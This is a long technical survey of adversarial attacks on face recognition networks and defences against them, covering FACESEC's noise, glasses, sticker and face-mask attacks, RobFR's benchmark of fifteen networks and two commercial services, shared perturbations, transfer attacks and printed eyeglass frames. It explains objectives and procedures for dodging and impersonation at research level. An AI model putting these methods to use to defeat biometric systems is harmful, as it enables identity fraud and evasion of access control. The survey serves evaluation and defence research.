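Every attack in FACESEC adds a change Mδ to the photograph x. The mask matrix M (unrelated to face masks) determines which pixels the attacker may alter. Faint noise can alter every pixel, while the glasses attack can alter only those inside the frames that Sharif and colleagues designed. Tong and colleagues designed two more attacks. One puts rectangular stickers on the cheeks and forehead, which they consider less important to recognition than the area the frames cover. The other puts a grid of colours, 16 across and 8 down, on a face mask.

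The table compares how much freedom each attack gives the attacker on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The area for glasses comes from *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019), which used the same frames.

| Perturbation | Share of the image | Largest change per value | Numbers the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 8 | 150,528 |
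| Glasses | about 6.5% | 255 | about 9,800 |
| Stickers | about 20% | 255 | about 30,000 |
| Face mask | about 25% | 255 | 384 |

The face mask covers more skin than the other two wearable objects, but it gives the attacker far fewer choices, with only three colour values for each of 128 cells. Tong and colleagues used this coarse grid because they did not think that cloth and non-woven fabric could carry a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel. They let the patterns on glasses and stickers vary freely because these are printed on glossy photo paper, which can carry that detail.

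To turn the grid into a mask, the program enlarges it to 160 by 80 pixels, so each cell becomes a square of 10 by 10. It then cuts the rectangle down the middle and warps each half to fit its side of the face. The warp is a perspective transformation, the same operation that makes a photographed page look rectangular again. The positions of the four corners before and after the warp determine the 3 by 3 matrix that describes it. The attacker can compute gradients through all these steps, so each round of the attack adjusts the 128 colours directly.

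Cloth can hold more detail than this. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) printed a 112-by-60-pixel pattern on a fabric mask, and in front of a camera it worked almost as well as the same pattern on paper. They had penalised abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, which may have helped the pattern survive printing.

FACESEC calls glasses, stickers and masks "physically realizable" because someone could make them, but its tests only edit digital images. Tong and colleagues argue that robustness to the simulated attack is a lower bound on robustness to the real one, since a real object faces extra constraints. This holds only if the simulation allows everything a real attacker could do. A 16 by 8 grid rules out finer patterns that people can evidently print, so the bound doesn't hold for masks in general.

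The formula also adds the mask's colours to the face instead of replacing the skin. If the code follows the formula, some of the face would show through each cell, whereas a real mask is opaque.

### One design for several people

A tailor-made perturbation takes time and money for every face. FACESEC's weaker attacker has to make one perturbation serve a batch of N people. An earlier method, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), goes through the images one at a time, finds the smallest change that fools the network on each, and combines these changes. Tong and colleagues wanted something faster that would also work for large changes in a small area. For dodging a closed-set system, their attacker solves

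max over δ of [ min over i = 1, …, N of ℓ(S(xᵢ + Mδ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

As before, ℓ is the classification error, which is low when the system confidently recognises the person. The inner minimum is the error for the person in the batch whom the system still recognises best under the perturbation. The outer maximum gives the perturbation that makes this error as large as possible, so that even this person is hard to recognise.

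Suppose five people share one pair of glasses, and their errors are currently 3.0, 1.2, 0.1, 2.5 and 0.8. One round goes as follows:

1. Put the current glasses on all five photographs and compute the five errors.
2. Select the lowest, 0.1. The system still gives the third person a probability of about 90%.
3. Compute the gradient of that one error with respect to the glasses, and add it to the momentum total from earlier rounds.
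4. Move every colour value in the glasses by a small step in the direction of the total.
5. Set back any value that has left the permitted range.

If the third person's error has risen to 0.9 and the others have barely changed, the next round works on the fifth person, whose error is 0.8. An attacker who maximised the average error could instead raise the first person's error from 3.0 to 6.0 without fooling anyone new.

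These experiments cover only dodging. Tong and colleagues called effective universal impersonation an open problem, but *SAP-DIFF* (2025) has since reported success rates of 73% to 99% for it.

### Results for up to twenty faces

For each N, Tong and colleagues divided the 100 test photographs into batches and computed one perturbation per batch, with full knowledge of the target. The table gives the percentage of photographs on which the attacker dodged a closed-set system.

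| Perturbation | Target | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | VGGFace | 94 | 86 | 31 | 15 |
| | FaceNet | 100 | 100 | 80 | 21 |
| | ArcFace18 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 8 |
| | ArcFace50 | 100 | 80 | 37 | 5 |
| | ArcFace101 | 96 | 91 | 24 | 3 |
| Glasses | VGGFace | 99 | 91 | 52 | 23 |
| | FaceNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| | ArcFace18 | 100 | 96 | 44 | 8 |
| | ArcFace50 | 99 | 81 | 38 | 7 |
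| | ArcFace101 | 98 | 71 | 19 | 2 |
| Stickers | VGGFace | 98 | 66 | 34 | 9 |
| | FaceNet | 100 | 100 | 98 | 61 |
| | ArcFace18 | 100 | 56 | 9 | 0 |
| | ArcFace50 | 91 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| | ArcFace101 | 93 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Face mask | VGGFace | 100 | 100 | 88 | 56 |
| | FaceNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| | ArcFace18 | 99 | 92 | 90 | 67 |
| | ArcFace50 | 99 | 98 | 81 | 72 |
| | ArcFace101 | 99 | 92 | 90 | 67 |

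When twenty people shared each design, face masks still succeeded on 56% to 91% of photographs, while noise succeeded on only 3% to 21%. Glasses and stickers kept a success rate above 60% against FaceNet but did poorly against the other models.

The face mask rows for ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 are identical at every N. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one row may be a copy of the other. The range from 56% to 91% doesn't depend on either row.

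### Why the rates fall so fast

Sharing a design must cost the attacker something, but many of these rates are lower than they need to be. Suppose an attacker has made two pairs of glasses, each for its own group of ten, and now has to serve all twenty people with one pair. They can simply take whichever pair fooled more people. That fools at least half as many people as the two pairs did together, so the success rate at N = 20 should never be less than half the rate at N = 10. (This assumes that each batch of twenty combines two of the batches of ten.)

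Thirteen of the twenty rows break this rule, including all five for noise, four for glasses and four for stickers. Noise against ArcFace18 succeeded 64% of the time at N = 10, so reusing the better design would give at least 32% at N = 20, but the reported rate is 8%. Some rates are too low however the batches were formed. Stickers fooled ArcFace18 on all 100 faces individually, so a design made for any one face in a batch of twenty would have succeeded at least 5% of the time, but the shared stickers never succeeded.

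The max-min method is a likely cause. In each round it works on the person who is hardest to hide, which makes sense if the attacker can hide everyone. If they can't, it may keep working on someone who can't be hidden while people who are easier to hide become recognizable again. The number of rounds may matter too. If FACESEC's usual limits of 40 rounds for noise and 200 for wearable attacks also applied here, a batch of twenty faces got an average of two rounds per face for noise and ten for wearable objects.

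The low rates for noise, glasses and stickers at N = 20 therefore show how this attack performed, and a better one would achieve higher rates. None of the mask rows breaks the rule. Masks also had higher rates than glasses and stickers with the same method and limit on rounds, so their lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The sampling error is also larger than it would be for 100 independent photographs. At N = 20, each combination of target and object has only five designs, and people who share a design tend to succeed or fail together.

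### Faces the attacker has never seen

FACESEC tests each design on the same photographs the attacker used to make it. This fits an attacker who sells the design to twenty known customers, but not one who sells it to strangers.

Zolfi and colleagues computed one mask pattern from photographs of 100 people and applied it digitally to about 20,000 photographs of 200 others. Against the ArcFace model used to make the pattern, the average cosine similarity between a person's masked and stored faces fell from about 0.7 to about 0.1, below the 0.38 threshold used in their later camera test. Patterns tailored to each person lowered it by only about 0.1 more. The shared pattern was made by minimising the average similarity over many faces, without concentrating on the hardest one, so a design can work widely without a max-min objective.

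They also measured the effect of a plain mask, which FACESEC does not. When the stored photographs showed bare faces, an ordinary blue mask lowered the similarity from 0.73 to 0.40. That is barely above their threshold, and some wearers would fall below it without any adversarial pattern. When they added masked versions of the stored photographs, the similarity for blue masks rose to 0.55.

FACESEC's masks could therefore succeed partly because they disturb a quarter of the image, whatever their colours. Tong and colleagues would have needed to test the same systems on faces with plain or randomly coloured masks to separate the two effects.

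### Are open-set systems more vulnerable?

Tong and colleagues claim that open-set systems are more vulnerable. When the attacker knew nothing about the target, the results supported this for wearable objects but not for noise. The success rates of wearable attacks also depended on the surrogate model. In a separate test with one surrogate at a time, most glasses and sticker attacks on open-set systems succeeded only about 20% of the time.

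The results for shared perturbations support the claim more strongly. These are the success rates at N = 20, in percent, with the closed-set rate first and the open-set rate second.

| Target | Noise | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 15 / 53 | 23 / 100 | 9 / 100 | 56 / 100 |
| FaceNet | 21 / 2 | 62 / 100 | 61 / 90 | 91 / 98 |
| ArcFace18 | 8 / 46 | 8 / 67 | 0 / 99 | 67 / 92 |
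| ArcFace50 | 5 / 47 | 7 / 62 | 0 / 0 | 72 / 94 |
| ArcFace101 | 3 / 41 | 2 / 65 | 0 / 97 | 67 / 100 |

The open-set rate is higher in 18 of the 20 comparisons, and the two exceptions look like faults in the data or the attack. Stickers against the open-set ArcFace50 have a reported success rate of 100% at N = 10 but 0% at N = 20. Reusing the better of two N = 10 designs would have given at least 50% at N = 20, and the rates for the other two ArcFace models are 99% and 97%. The zero is probably a misprint, so it is safest to ignore it.

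The success rate of noise against the open-set FaceNet fell from 100% at N = 1 to 2% at N = 5, and stayed there at N = 10 and N = 20. Noise designed for only one person in each batch of five would have reached 20%, so the optimisation must have failed. The rate would stay at 2% if the noise had no effect and the system failed to match two of the 100 people anyway. In the table, this result is an exception to Tong and colleagues' statement that open-set systems are more fragile to shared perturbations "of all types", but it isn't evidence that open-set systems resist noise.

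The difference may come more from the rules of each test than from the networks. To dodge the open-set system, an attacker only has to push one similarity score below a threshold, and FACESEC's strict threshold makes that easier. To dodge the closed-set system, the attacker has to make the network score one of 99 other people higher than the attacker's true identity. The closed-set system has also trained on 150 photographs of each person, while the open-set system compares the attacker with a single stored photograph. Repeating the open-set test at several thresholds would show how much of the gap comes from the threshold.

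### A defence trained on rectangles

In the last experiment, Tong and colleagues retrained all five closed-set systems with DOA ("defense against occlusion attacks"). Wu and colleagues developed DOA after finding that ordinary adversarial training, which uses faint noise, gave little protection against attacks using glasses. Two of DOA's three inventors also worked on FACESEC.

DOA is adversarial training with a different attack. For each training photograph, the program slides a grey rectangle, covering about 10% of the image, across the face to find the position that causes the largest error. It then uses PGD to fill the rectangle with an adversarial pattern, and trains the network to identify the person correctly despite it. The idea is that glasses, stickers and many other objects also hide part of a face, so a network trained against the worst rectangle might resist them too.

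DOA partly protected VGGFace, the network for which Wu and colleagues had designed the face recognition version. The defended system still recognised more than 70% of faces with adversarial glasses or stickers. But face masks succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five defended systems, including VGGFace. The exception was FaceNet, where DOA cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but gave considerably less protection against glasses and stickers.

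The masks may have defeated most of the defended systems because of their size. Wu and colleagues had tested DOA against square patches of increasing size on a VGGFace classifier for ten people. They also tested it against noise, which FACESEC did not do. The table gives the percentage of faces that three versions of the classifier still recognised.

| Training | Noise, budget 8 | Patch, 10% of image | Patch, 20% | Patch, 25% |
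|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 41 | 10 | 6 |
| On noise, budget rising to 16 | 74 | 34 | 24 | 19 |
| DOA, rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels | 0 | 98 | 81 | 24 |

DOA's accuracy drops from 81% to 24% as the patch grows from 20% to 25% of the image. FACESEC's stickers cover about 20% and its masks about 25%, so the VGGFace results fit this pattern. DOA also held up when Wu and colleagues tested it against triangles and a heart, but the heart covered only 8% of the face, so that test varied the shape without exceeding the size of the training rectangles.

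The largest object did the least damage to FaceNet, so size can't explain that result. Tong and colleagues explain it only by saying that the defence depends on both the perturbation and the architecture.

The first column of the table shows that DOA was no better than ordinary training against noise with FACESEC's budget of 8. Wu and colleagues expected this, because noise alters every pixel and DOA assumes that the attacker changes only a small part of the scene. The classifier trained on noise resisted noise fairly well, but it did slightly worse than the classifier with no defence against patches covering 10% of the image.

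### What one attack can show about a defence

DOA would look effective if it were tested only with glasses on VGGFace or only with masks on FaceNet. Both results are correct, but neither measures how well the defended system resists an attacker who can choose another object. To judge that, an operator needs the success rate of the best available attack. For the defended FaceNet, this is the rate for glasses or stickers, which is higher than the 24% for masks.

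Later work found the same problem in other defences. *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared several defences on classifiers for 100 people, using the small network MobileFaceNet and an attacker who knew the network. The table gives the percentage of faces that each defended system still recognised under dodging attacks. SAC and RADAP both use a second network to find adversarial patches and cover them. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image in turn and compares the resulting predictions.

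| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | 80 | 3 | 25 | 1 |
| PatchCleanser | 93 | 5 | 63 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 93 | 31 | 91 | 79 |
| RADAP, basic version | 94 | 91 | 93 | 87 |

A test with stickers alone would make SAC look almost as good as RADAP, but with glasses SAC recognised only 31% of faces and RADAP 91%. DOA did badly against all three objects, including the glasses it had resisted on VGGFace. DOA got only 80% of faces right even without an attack, so Liu and colleagues, who were promoting their own method, may not have tuned it for this network. Still, their result is a second reason not to assume that DOA's success on VGGFace carries over to other networks.

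The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as the object. The RADAP figures above assume an attacker who knew the recognition network but ignored the network that detects patches. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker target both, accuracy fell from 91% to 16% with glasses and from 87% to 5% with the respirator mask. They then added a step that divides the detected area into a coarse grid and covers whole squares, which raised accuracy under the same attack to about 82% for both objects.

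SAC lost much less accuracy in that test, falling only from 91% to 89% with stickers when the attacker took the defence into account. But *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which ran such attacks on systems that locate objects in images, found SAC easy to bypass. The two tests differ in task and attack details, so SAC's good result on faces may not hold against a different attack method.

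## RobFR: fifteen models and two commercial services under small pixel changes

FACESEC compares many kinds of attacker on five systems. RobFR, which Yang and colleagues released in 2020 and revised in 2021, tests only small pixel changes, but on 26 targets: fifteen ordinary networks, nine defended ones, and face comparison services from Microsoft and Tencent.

The fifteen ordinary networks fall into three groups. Four are the public models FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. Six share CosFace's loss function and differ in architecture, from MobileFace with 1.2 million parameters to ResNet50 with 40 million. The other five share one architecture, IResNet50, and differ in loss function.

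All the tests are verification tests. LFW supplies 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person. Yang and colleagues also used YouTube Faces, taking one frame from each video in a pair; CFP-FP, which pairs frontal views with profiles; and MegaFace, from which they drew 6,000 pairs at random. They report similar conclusions on all four datasets, and the figures below are for LFW. With 3,000 pairs for each goal, the 95% margin of error on a success rate is at most about 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for FACESEC's 100 photographs.

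### Three measures from one search

To find the smallest successful budget for a pair, Yang and colleagues raise the budget until the attack works, then narrow the gap between the last failure and the first success by halving it ten times. They can derive all three of their measures from this one number per pair.

The most complete measure is a curve that shows the share of pairs on which the attacker succeeds at each budget. The success rate at a fixed budget is the height of the curve at that budget. The median smallest perturbation is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%.

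An operator's most direct question is how often an attack succeeds. A success rate measures this, but it becomes uninformative near 0% or 100%. Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, attacked MobileFace with full access and a budget of 4, half the usual 8. They dodged recognition on 99.2% of pairs and impersonated the victim on 100%. If several networks all have rates like these, the rates can't show which is stronger.

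Comparisons between success rates can mislead for the same reason. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) measured how much an attack weakens when the recognition system aligns the face instead of shrinking the whole photograph. Across six budgets from 8 to 32, the drop in success rate varied from 2.7 to 22.2 points and was largest at the middle budgets. The underlying change in cosine similarity hardly varied, with its largest value only 1.34 times its smallest.

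The median avoids this problem but doesn't show how many pairs are easy to attack. Suppose two networks both have a median of 2. On the first, almost every pair needs a change between 1.5 and 2.5, while on the second, a fifth of the pairs need only 0.3. An attacker who can choose among a hundred victims would find the second network much easier to attack. The curve would show this difference, although curves for fifteen networks are harder to compare than fifteen medians.

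All three measures also depend on the attack, because the search finds the smallest change that a particular attack can achieve, which may not be the smallest that exists. To dodge ArcFace, the median change in the averaged L2 norm was 1.09 with the single-step fast gradient sign method, 0.83 with the basic iterative method, and 0.79 with an attack by Carlini and Wagner. This last attack treats the size of the change as the thing to minimise:

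minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(τ − D(x′, r), 0).

Here x′ is the altered photograph, D is its squared distance from the reference photograph r, and τ is the system's threshold. While the system still matches the two faces, the second term is positive, and minimizing it increases D. Once D passes τ, that term is zero and the attack only minimizes the change to the photograph. A binary search finds the weight c that balances the two terms.

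### Why RobFR uses norm budgets

Yang and colleagues considered FACESEC's approach and rejected it for a large benchmark. They argue that the success of a patch depends on its position, shape and scale on each particular face, which makes a fair comparison difficult when thousands of photographs vary in pose, expression and lighting. A norm budget gives every pair and every network the same limit, and no one has to decide where the patch goes. FACESEC's results support part of this argument, since its ranking of defended systems changed with the object the attacker wore. (Yang and colleagues describe FACESEC as a test of sticker attacks, but it also includes faint noise.)

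The choice leaves out every attack that changes some pixels a lot. These include anything worn on the face and semantic edits, which make a face look slightly older or turn the head while keeping the person recognisable. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, made such edits with an image generator and full access to the target network. At a moderate setting, the share of genuine pairs that an ArcFace network accepted fell from 99.5% to 74.1%. A budget of 8 levels per pixel would rule out most such edits, so a network's result in RobFR is little evidence of how well it resists them.

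RobFR also skips the steps before the network, since the attack starts from the finished crop. This assumes the attacker can deliver exactly the pixel values they computed. Someone who uploads a photograph usually can't, because the system will align and resize it. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the momentum attack, which RobFR also uses, and found that shifting the grid on which the software samples the photograph by half a pixel reduced dodging success by up to 55.5 points.

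An attacker can recover much of that loss by including the alignment step in the gradient calculation. Parlayıcı and colleagues gained 24 to 58 points this way on three modern networks and a commercial service that they had not used to compute the attack. Their attacks covered whole photographs and had a budget of 16, so these figures don't apply directly to RobFR. But they suggest that RobFR's results on cropped faces overstate how well an attacker who ignores alignment would do.

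### Accurate networks are still easy to fool

An attacker with full access to the model needed only very small pixel changes. Under the basic iterative method, the median L-infinity change that dodged recognition ranged from 1.06 levels out of 255 for SphereFace to 1.78 for IResNet50 with CosFace's loss. For impersonation, the range was 0.77 to 1.41. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so in practice the attacker would have to round such changes to 1 or 2.

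Yang and colleagues conclude that highly accurate methods such as ArcFace and CosFace "do not have a positive effect on robustness". Their figures support a weaker claim, because accuracy and the median dodging change have a correlation of about 0.73 across the fifteen networks (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). The three networks with 99.7% accuracy have medians of 1.59 to 1.78, compared with 1.17 to 1.41 for the three with 99.2%. For impersonation, the correlation is only about 0.33.

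More accurate networks were therefore somewhat harder to dodge, but only by about half a level out of 255, which is too little to protect anyone. The most accurate networks are also among the largest, so accuracy may not be the cause. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues write that accurate methods fail to "substantially improve" robustness, and that wording fits the data.

### Defences against weak and strong attacks

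Three of the nine defended models change the photograph before the network receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels, and random resizing and padding (R&P) changes the image's size and position unpredictably.

The other six use adversarial training on CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of face photographs. The attacked training images are made with nine PGD steps of one level each, within a budget of 8. PGD-AT is the basic version, and four variants combine it with the loss functions of other face recognition methods. TRADES instead trains the network to be accurate on clean photographs and to give similar outputs for the clean and attacked versions.

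The table gives the median smallest change that dodged recognition. The middle three columns use the averaged L2 norm and the last uses L-infinity. The undefended network is IResNet50 with an ordinary softmax loss. Yang and colleagues do not name the network behind the three transformations, but the undefended network has the same accuracy, and its medians are very close to those for bit-depth reduction.

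| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Single step, L2 | Iterative, L2 | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Iterative, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 2.46 | 1.36 | 0.75 | 2.77 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| R&P | 99.4 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.86 | 4.56 |
| PGD-AT | 91.3 | 4.14 | 2.37 | 2.06 | 10.34 |
| TRADES | 91.0 | 4.37 | 2.70 | 2.38 | 10.59 |
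| SphereFace-AT | 88.9 | 3.31 | 1.72 | 1.43 | 9.88 |
| AM-AT | 85.0 | 3.78 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 9.88 |
| CosFace-AT | 86.2 | 3.67 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 9.83 |
| ArcFace-AT | 87.7 | 3.43 | 2.16 | 1.86 | 9.89 |

JPEG compression seems to help against weak attacks but not strong ones. It nearly doubled the change that the single-step attack needed, from 1.30 to 2.46, and raised the change that the iterative attack needed by about 60%. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the median change needed was slightly lower than with no defence.

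Random resizing held up better, and under Carlini and Wagner's attack it matched ArcFace-AT without ArcFace-AT's loss of accuracy. This result probably overstates its robustness. An attacker who knows that the system resizes at random can average the gradient over many random resizings, which Parlayıcı and colleagues call the standard remedy. Yang and colleagues don't describe doing this, so their attack may have adapted to one resizing and then failed on the next.

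How well filters of this kind work also depends on what the attack changes. Shapira and colleagues tested JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters against attackers who did not know about them. The filters raised accuracy by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate, an attack that leaves faint pixel noise along with its visible edits. Against the researchers' own attack, which appears to change only visible features such as age and pose, the best filter raised accuracy by 6 points.

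Adversarial training gave the largest improvement. The median L-infinity change needed for dodging rose from between 1 and 2 levels to about 10, above the training budget of 8. With a budget of 8, even an attacker with full access would fail on more than half of the pairs. The gain was smaller in the L2 norm, which was not used in training. For the ArcFace loss, the median under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack slightly more than doubled, from 0.81 to 1.86, while the median under the iterative L-infinity attack rose almost sixfold, from 1.72 to 9.89.

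### What adversarial training costs

The ordinary networks in RobFR are 98.2% to 99.7% accurate, and the adversarially trained ones are 85.0% to 91.3% accurate. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of IResNet50 with the ArcFace loss from 99.7% to 87.7%, so it made about forty times as many errors.

Even these figures understate the problem for a system that must keep strangers out, because they use the threshold with the best overall accuracy. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested four adversarially trained models from RobFR's software library at two thresholds. The table gives the share of genuine pairs each model accepted.

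| Model | Genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.1% | Genuine pairs accepted at the most accurate threshold | False match rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ArcFace loss | 38.9% | 84.2% | 7.2% |
| PGD-AT, CosFace loss | 28.5% | 84.0% | 9.7% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 12.8% | 59.5% | 16.6% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 51.9% | 88.5% | 8.7% |

At the most accurate threshold, the first model would accept about one in fourteen strangers. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the rate FACESEC used, it would reject three in five legitimate users. Its accuracy at the first threshold works out to 88.5%, close to the 87.7% that Yang and colleagues report for ArcFace-AT, so the two are probably the same model or nearly the same.

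This changes what RobFR's dodging results mean. A pair that the system already fails to match needs no change. At the stricter threshold, three of the four models fail to match more than half of genuine pairs, so their median dodging change would be zero. The models show resistance of about 10 levels only at thresholds that few operators would accept.

The same study also attacked these models with generated faces, which have no original photograph and therefore no perturbation budget. Against the first model, faces computed on another network matched the victim in 9% to 40% of attempts at the looser threshold, depending on the kind of face generated, and in 0.5% to 4% at the stricter one. The study included a model by Paik and colleagues with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, which accepted 84% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%. An attacker who could query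 its similarity scores still impersonated victims with generated faces in 76% to 91% of attempts, because the guarantee covers only small changes to an existing photograph.

### Newer adversarial training

Later methods try to preserve the network's accuracy by starting from a trained model and including a separate term for clean photographs in the training objective. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) copies a trained ArcFace network and trains only the copy. The copy learns to match the original's embedding of a clean photograph, whether it receives that photograph or an attacked version. The purpose is to stop identities leaking from software that disguises faces in images.

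StyleAT combines three objectives: accuracy on clean photographs, resistance to semantic edits, and resistance to those edits combined with pixel noise of up to 24 levels. To reduce computation, Shapira and colleagues trained with weak versions of the attacks, using three rounds for the edits and two for the noise. Training still took about four days on eight graphics processors.

At a false match rate of 1%, the defended ResNet accepted 99.5% of genuine pairs from LFW, compared with 99.1% for the undefended one. The test had 216 pairs, so the difference is a single pair, and it is safe to conclude only that accuracy did not fall. When an attacker with full access made moderate semantic edits, the defense raised accuracy from 70.8% to 84.3%. Against the largest edits, it raised accuracy from 39.5% to 50.7%, but on a second dataset, VGG-Face, the gain against those edits was less than one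 point.

This is a much better trade-off than RobFR found, but for a different attack. StyleAT's main tests use semantic edits rather than norm-bounded noise, so they don't show whether a network can stay this accurate while resisting pixel changes as well as RobFR's models do. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, adversarial training in general shares DOA's weakness against attacks not used in training.

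### Every network as a surrogate

In the black-box tests, Yang and colleagues used each of the fifteen networks in turn as the surrogate and tested the resulting images on the other fourteen. They raised the number of rounds from 20 to 100 and fixed the budget at 8 for L-infinity and 4 for the averaged L2 norm. Each target faced images from fourteen surrogates, so its results don't depend on a single choice of surrogate.

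Attacks transferred well between networks of the same architectural family and between networks with similar loss functions. They transferred least easily to and from FaceNet, whose architecture and loss are unusual for this group. Yang and colleagues suggest that operators could limit transfer attacks by choosing a combination of architecture and loss unlike those of common public models. That would help only while the combination stayed secret.

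Li and Shao later ran a similar test on twelve networks of these kinds, using 3,000 LFW pairs for each goal, the same L-infinity budget of 8, and ten rounds. The table gives their dodging success rates, in percent, for the four best-known models. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary momentum attack and the second is for landmark-guided cutout, which Yang and colleagues introduced in RobFR.

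| Surrogate | Target: FaceNet | Target: SphereFace | Target: CosFace | Target: ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | – | 70.1 / 71.8 | 62.2 / 63.5 | 45.4 / 46.1 |
| SphereFace | 63.2 / 63.9 | – | 95.6 / 96.1 | 62.4 / 63.4 |
| CosFace | 61.5 / 65.0 | 92.3 / 97.9 | – | 67.2 / 68.2 |
| ArcFace | 61.6 / 63.6 | 82.2 / 83.4 | 78.7 / 79.7 | – |

Images altered to fool either SphereFace or CosFace, which share an architecture in RobFR, also fooled the other more than 90% of the time. An attacker with access only to FaceNet would dodge ArcFace less than half the time.

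### Landmark-guided cutout

Landmark-guided cutout (LGC) is meant to make attacks less dependent on the surrogate. Yang and colleagues produced attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, and found that face recognition networks relied on different regions of the same photograph. They had expected some agreement, because networks that classify everyday objects tend to rely on similar regions. If the surrogate relies mainly on the eyes, the attack will concentrate its changes there, and a target that relies more on the nose may be unaffected.

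LGC repeatedly hides some of the most informative parts of the face, so that the attack has to work with the rest. A separate program first locates the landmarks. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Pick four landmarks at random.
2. Black out a square of 7 by 7 pixels around each one.
3. Compute the gradient of the distance between this partly hidden face and the reference photograph.
4. Use this gradient for an ordinary momentum step on the full image.

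The black squares are used only to calculate the gradient and don't appear in the finished image. They cover at most 196 of the 12,544 pixels in a 112 by 112 crop, or about 1.6%. The gradient is zero for hidden pixels, so only momentum from earlier rounds changes them in that round. Yang and colleagues found that LGC transferred better than the three older attacks they tried, and better than hiding squares of the same total area at random positions. LGC worked best with a moderate number and size of squares.

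Li and Shao found a much smaller benefit. In their dodging tests, LGC beat the plain momentum attack in 35 of the 36 combinations of surrogate and target and tied in the other, but its average lead was only about 1 point. Their setup may have put LGC at a disadvantage, because it hides different landmarks in every round and their ten rounds gave it far less variety than the 100 in RobFR. Li and Shao were also presenting a competing method.

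They agree that face recognition networks attend to different features, but they object to hiding landmarks. A face with missing parts is no longer a normal input, so the network's attention on it may reveal little about how other networks treat a complete face. Their alternative relies on a surrogate's attention shifting to new features as noise accumulates on the image. They run the momentum attack once, record this attention in one of the surrogate's middle layers at every round, and sum the records. A second attack then disrupts all the recorded features at once. Across the twelve combinations in the table above, this raised dodging success over plain momentum by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 1.7 for LGC.

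### Microsoft and Tencent

The most realistic part of RobFR is its test of two commercial services whose networks and training data were unknown to the attackers. Yang and colleagues used LGC to compute adversarial images on ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace, then submitted them to both services. The attacks on Microsoft's service succeeded in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. The attacks succeeded less often against Tencent's service, but Yang and colleagues still judged it too unreliable for security-critical use.

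The services were 98.8% and 99.5% accurate on clean LFW pairs, so ordinary mistakes account for very little of these rates. The thresholds matter more, because a stricter one would have made impersonation harder and dodging easier. Yang and colleagues again used each service's most accurate threshold.

These results date from 2020 and 2021, and a provider can replace the network behind its service at any time. In newer tests, *SAP-DIFF* used adversarial patches to impersonate people on three Chinese services, with widely different results. With FaceNet as the only surrogate, it succeeded in 3.5% of attempts on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and none on Aliyun. With an ensemble of surrogates, the rate rose to 75.5% on Face++, but only to 19.5% on iFLYTEK and 5.5% on Aliyun. Patches and faint noise are different attacks, so these rates do not show whether commercial services have become safer since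 RobFR.

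## Attacks worn on the face and tested in front of a camera

The pixel changes that fooled RobFR's networks are too small to reproduce on something worn on the face. Their median size was 1 or 2 levels out of 255, much smaller than an ordinary printer's errors. For *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed and scanned adversarial patterns and found that the colours were off by an average of 22.9 levels. An attacker in front of a camera needs a change that survives printing, lighting and movement.

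### Printed glasses

Sharif and colleagues confined the change to eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of the face image and don't look out of place. They had full access to the three closed-set networks they attacked. One was VGGFace, which recognised 2,622 celebrities. They built the other two from it by keeping the first 37 layers and training a new final layer, for ten people in one network and 143 in the other. Both groups included the three researchers who would wear the glasses, because a closed-set network misidentifies anyone it wasn't trained to recognise, even without the glasses.

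In simulation, attempts to dodge recognition with the glasses always succeeded on all three networks. Impersonation always succeeded on the two smaller networks and succeeded in 92% of attempts on VGGFace.

For glasses that people would actually wear, the researchers extended the attacker's objective. To impersonate person t, they looked for the pattern r that minimises

Σₓ ℓ(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r).

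The first term sums the classification error ℓ of the network f over several photographs x of the wearer, because a pattern computed for only one photograph may stop working when the wearer turns their head slightly. A pattern that works on thirty photographs is more likely to work on a new one.

TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly the colours change:

TV(r) = Σ √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ),

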